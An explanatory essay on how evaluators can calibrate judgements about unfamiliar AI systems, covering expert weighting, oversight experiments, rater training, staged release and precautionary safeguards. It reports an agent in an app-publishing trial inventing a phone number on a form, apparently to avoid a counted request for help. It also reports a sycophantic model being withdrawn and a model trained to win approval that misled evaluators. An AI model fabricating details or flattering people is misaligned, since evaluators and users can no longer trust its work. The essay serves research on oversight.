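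Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. With N seed questions, pₖ as the expected share of true answers in range k and sₖ as the actual share, the mismatch is

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large, which statisticians calculate from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate informativeness score rises as the expert's ranges narrow. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers can set the weight to zero for anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

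In this invented example, two experts answer 20 seed questions.

| | Perfect match | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mismatch T | 0 | 0.89 | 6.15 |
| Accuracy score | 1 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | – | 1.0 | 2.0 |
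| Share of the weight | – | 80% | 20% |

Expert B gave much narrower ranges, but six true answers fell outside them when only two should have. The loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in informativeness, so B gets less weight than A. If A then puts the chance that a new model has a dangerous ability at 10% and B puts it at 40%, the weighted estimate is 16%, compared with 25% for a simple average.

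Performance weighting has a good record in other fields. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how much different ways of combining experts' answers improved on the plain average of their median estimates. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved predictions by 29%, and weighting the distributions by performance improved predictions by 58%.

The scores need enough seed questions to be stable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice to use more than ten, and notes that each extra question takes more of the experts' time. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions,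 the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

This could easily happen with AI. If all the seed questions concern test scores of models from the same few months, one unexpected advance will make every expert look overconfident. In the example above, if the 20 questions provided only as much information as 12 independent ones, the simplest correction would raise Expert B's share of the weight from 20% to 39%.

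Published AI risk estimates do not appear to have used Cooke's weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a looser procedure in which experts do simple calibration exercises, make estimates, discuss them with colleagues and experienced forecasters, and revise them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this procedure with nine cybersecurity experts, who each had to make 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Adding 20 seed questions would have increased their work by 40%.

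A closer application of Cooke's method treats AI models as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used it to combine several language models' answers to a hard multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. However, the exam has an answer key, and the seed questions came from the same subjects as the other questions.

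Risk estimates have no such answer key. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that nobody can check a model of biological attacks against attacks that have not happened, so the model's numbers remain structured expert opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 specialists at a workshop reached much the same view of catastrophic AI risks in general. They also thought that very few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes replacing expert panels, which can take months to organise, with language models. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could be circular, because the estimates would come from the same kind of system being assessed.

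Seed questions have to be about earlier systems, so a high score shows that an expert understands those systems. That skill may not carry over to a new one, as it did not for Reader 3 in the study by Russell and colleagues. Organisers could partly avoid this problem by using questions whose answers become known during the study. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* counts these as legitimate seed questions. For example, evaluators could predict the new model's results on tests that will finish within a week, and organisers could then weight their longer-range estimates by how accurate those predictions were.

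### Checking non-experts against better-informed judges

Some evaluators have to approve work they do not fully understand, with help from an AI model that may be wrong. Researchers can test how accurately they judge such work by choosing a task that is too hard for the evaluators but not for specialists. The evaluators reach a verdict with the model's help, and the researchers then check it with specialists or against a reliable answer key.

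Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions outside their knowledge and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. They could question an unreliable chatbot as much as they liked. On both tasks, they did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it.

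Later experiments gave the non-experts other kinds of help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its criticism to a person's 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

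Wen and colleagues found the opposite with a model that was rewarded in training for winning approval and that argued for only one answer. Whether a model helps evaluators therefore seems to depend on what its training rewarded and on whether anyone argues the other side. Evaluators cannot assume that the gains in one experiment will carry over to a system trained differently.

An organisation can also use the design to measure its own reviewers. Suppose non-experts approve 2,000 of a model's reports and specialists recheck a random 100 of them. If 12 of the 100 are wrong, then probably between 6% and 20% of all the approved reports are wrong. Rechecking the sample takes specialists a twentieth of the time they would need to check every report, and the organisation can repeat it as the model changes.

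The design requires someone who can tell which answers are correct. In the experiments, the researchers created the gap in knowledge themselves by hiding a passage or limiting the time, so they could still score the answers. If a first-of-its-kind system produces work that no specialist can judge, nobody can score it. The experiments could still show which forms of help work as the gap widens, but evaluators would have to extrapolate from those results to the new system's work.

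### Training raters with shared examples

Employers had to calibrate raters long before AI developers did, because managers who assess the same employee often disagree. In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains what each level of performance means and shows examples, often on film. The raters score the examples, and the trainer then tells them the scores experts agreed on and why. This teaches raters to use a common standard instead of their own idea of good work.

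David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt combined the available experiments in 1994 and found that this training improved the accuracy of ratings by 0.83 standard deviations on average. That would move a typical untrained rater from the 50th percentile to about the 80th. A larger review by Sylvia Roch and colleagues in 2012 found a smaller average gain of 0.50 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 69th percentile. Most of the experiments measured accuracy by comparing raters' scores with scores that experts had agreed on beforehand.

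Warning people about common mistakes is less reliable. In 1980 John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that raters trained to avoid giving everyone similar or generous marks became less accurate. They had learned to spread their marks out whether or not the performances differed. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical of a new model might similarly lower their ratings without making them more accurate.

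In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a related method for rating AI answers about the news. Their company, Forum AI, tests prospective experts on cases it has already scored and on ambiguous ones. It then interviews senior specialists about how they judge particular answers, writes up their reasoning as a set of standards, and revises any standard that raters keep disagreeing on. On new material, two experts reached chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and 0.72 on neutrality.

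These figures are high compared with the near-chance agreement among safety researchers in *TASTE*. But news sources are a familiar subject, and agreement shows only that two people applied the standards in the same way. Goldfarb and colleagues send unresolved disputes to a larger group and settle them by majority vote if necessary, so every item gets a label even when experienced people still disagree.

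For a first-of-its-kind system, the trainer has no examples with agreed scores. Training raters on examples from older models could teach them all the same outdated clues. A developer could reduce this risk by adding examples from the new system during the first days of testing, starting with those that specialists can check completely. Raters would then share a standard for part of what the system does, but it might not apply to the rest.

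### Predictions recorded before testing

Evaluators can also learn from the new system itself, as long as they record their predictions before they see the results. For every planned test, each evaluator writes down the range of results they expect and what the team will do if the result falls outside it. Without this record, people tend to believe afterward that they expected the result.

Practice of this kind improves forecasts in other fields. In forecasting tournaments on world politics from 2011 to 2015, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Forecasters answered many questions, most of which resolved within months.

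Suppose an evaluator gives an 80% range for each of ten tests of a new model, and six results fall outside their ranges. A calibrated evaluator should expect two misses. If the tests were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 0.6%, which would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If all six results were higher than predicted, they may instead share a single cause, such as a better training method. The evaluator might then be well calibrated in general and wrong only about that cause. Either way, the evaluator should widen the remaining ranges, and should also raise them if the misses seem to share a cause.

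By recording predictions and checking them against results, evaluators can quickly correct their judgments about abilities that tests measure. This helps little with a claim that a model will not cause a disaster within a year, because evaluators must decide whether to release the model long before the year is over.

### Release in steps

A developer that releases a model to a few people first can learn from their use while any harm is still small. OpenAI did this with GPT-2. The rule for clean tests shows what a step-by-step release can achieve. After n uses without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the next step adds k times as many uses as all the previous steps together, the expected number of failures in it is at most about

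(3/n) × kn = 3k.

| Uses added at each step | Upper bound on expected failures in the next step | Steps from 1,000 uses to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before (k = 1) | 3 | 20 |
| Nine times as many (k = 9) | 27 | 6 |

Small steps limit the damage but take longer. If each step lasts two weeks, twenty steps take about nine months, and by then the developer may have a newer model. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, even three expected failures are far too many, so the developer needs some other evidence before the first step.

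The bound also depends on early users resembling later ones and on the developer noticing failures. A company that starts with trusted security firms will learn how the model behaves for them, but not how it behaves for criminals. Most importantly, the developer must be able to stop the deployment. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

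### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving AI agents a few long tasks in real settings and having people closely study what happens. Earlier examples include an agent that ran a small office shop and a group of agents that wrote a compiler. Unlike in a benchmark, people can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The organisers can also spend thousands of dollars on one attempt, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

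In the researchers' own first trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple accepted it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where to find a password. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on making and submitting the app, and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

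The records also showed faults that a pass result alone would have hidden. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a telephone number instead of asking for one, although it had asked for help with the password. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple's reviewers approved the app anyway, so even outside approval was a weak sign of quality.

The organisers told the agent that this was an evaluation. They argue that this matters less in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. It may matter more for the agent's conduct. The organisers had said in their instructions that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged the agent to invent the number.

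One success in one attempt proves that something is possible, but the true success rate could still be as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials cannot rank models, that they are hard to repeat, and that reviewers may miss things in very long records. They recommend publishing the records, the costs and every human intervention so that others can check the conclusions.

The main attraction of such trials is that evaluators of an unfamiliar system don't need a test built for its range. They see what the system does and can revise their idea of its typical mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that taking part makes people better at judging the next system, although researchers could easily study this by recording participants' predictions before and after.

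### How regulators handle new devices and new drugs

US law has a procedure for medical devices with no predecessor. Most makers of moderate-risk devices get approval by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device without a predecessor automatically falls into the highest of three risk classes. Its maker can then submit a De Novo request to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which moves the device into a lower class if general rules and special controls for that type give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Later makers can use the device as the predecessor for their own products.

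In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The maker tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. It correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. Although the system was the first of its kind, the disease was already known, and specialists could establish which patients had it. The maker had also stated exactly what the device was for.

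A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so evaluators cannot draw the equivalent of a representative patient sample. Special controls are hard to write when nobody knows the typical faults. The De Novo route also suits only low and moderate risks, so it would not help with a model that might assist in making weapons.

Drug researchers face greater uncertainty when they first give a new substance to people. Under FDA guidance from 2005, they find the highest dose that causes no harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by at least ten. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, dividing by 6.2 gives a human equivalent of about 8, so the first human dose would be at most 0.8. Researchers then raise the dose in steps while doctors watch the volunteers.

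This procedure failed in London in 2006. Six volunteers received TGN1412, a drug that acted on the immune system in a new way, at a dose 500 times smaller than monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill but survived. Scientists later found that the drug's target is on certain human immune cells but not on the same cells in those monkeys. The researchers had also dosed the volunteers only minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first one's reaction was clear. European regulators afterwards advised researchers to treat one person first and wait, and to base the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect.

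Drug trials depend on a dose that researchers can lower, a stand-in that reacts roughly as people do, and harm that appears soon and is limited to a few volunteers who agreed to the risk. AI evaluators have only partial equivalents. A smaller version of a model may lack the dangerous ability, much as the monkeys did not have the reaction. Limiting a model's users and permissions works somewhat like a low dose, but a single user can use a dangerous ability to harm people who never agreed to take part. The rule of treating one volunteer first is easier to apply to AI, since a developer can wait for the results of one small deployment before starting another.

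### Which default to use when calibration fails

Even after using all these methods, evaluators will sometimes be unable to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability. The developer must then either assume the model has it until someone rules it out, or assume the model doesn't until someone finds evidence that it does.

Suppose safeguards cost c, the expected harm from an unprotected model with the ability is H, and safeguards prevent a share r of that harm. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, safeguards are worth their cost when

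p · r · H > c, or p > c / (rH).

If the harm is 100 times the cost of the safeguards and they prevent 80% of it, the threshold is 1.25%. An evaluator whose defensible estimates run from 5% to 40% need not settle on one, because safeguards are justified at every estimate in that range. But in the earlier example with three reference classes, the base rates ran from 0.2% to 20%, on both sides of the threshold, so the decision depends on the choice of default.

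In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. The stricter standard added filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level up, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary standard.

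The industry has partly adopted the same default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests of whether a model removes a bottleneck to serious harm, such as a novice attacker's lack of laboratory skills. If the model does, developers may add precautionary safeguards or run more realistic tests, without first showing that an attack would succeed.

Treating the ability as present has drawbacks. Filters turn away some legitimate biologists, and security measures slow a company's own researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 Anthropic study of such filters, reported 0.38 percentage points more refusals in ordinary use, or 3,800 per million requests, and 23.7% more computing. If the only safe response were to withhold the model, people would lose all of its benefits because of a danger that may not exist. These drawbacks also tend to last, since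 evaluators who could not rule out the ability in one model will find it even harder to rule out in a more capable successor.

Requiring positive evidence keeps harmless models available and spares developers needless work. It works well when evaluators can detect the abilities a model has, but they don't know whether they can do so with an unfamiliar system. It also gives developers an incentive to look less hard.

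Jackson and colleagues suggest that the standard of evidence should depend on the decision. Someone choosing which safeguard to improve first can work with rough or low estimates, while someone declaring a risk acceptable may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound. By that reasoning, a developer could assume a model has a catastrophic ability when the safeguards against it are narrow and easy to lift later, but ask for positive evidence before restricting a model over minor or reversible harms. Anthropic's decision is consistent with this, because the company could relax the filters on Opus 4 if later tests showed they were unnecessary, whereas a developer that had published the weights without safeguards could not have added them afterwards.
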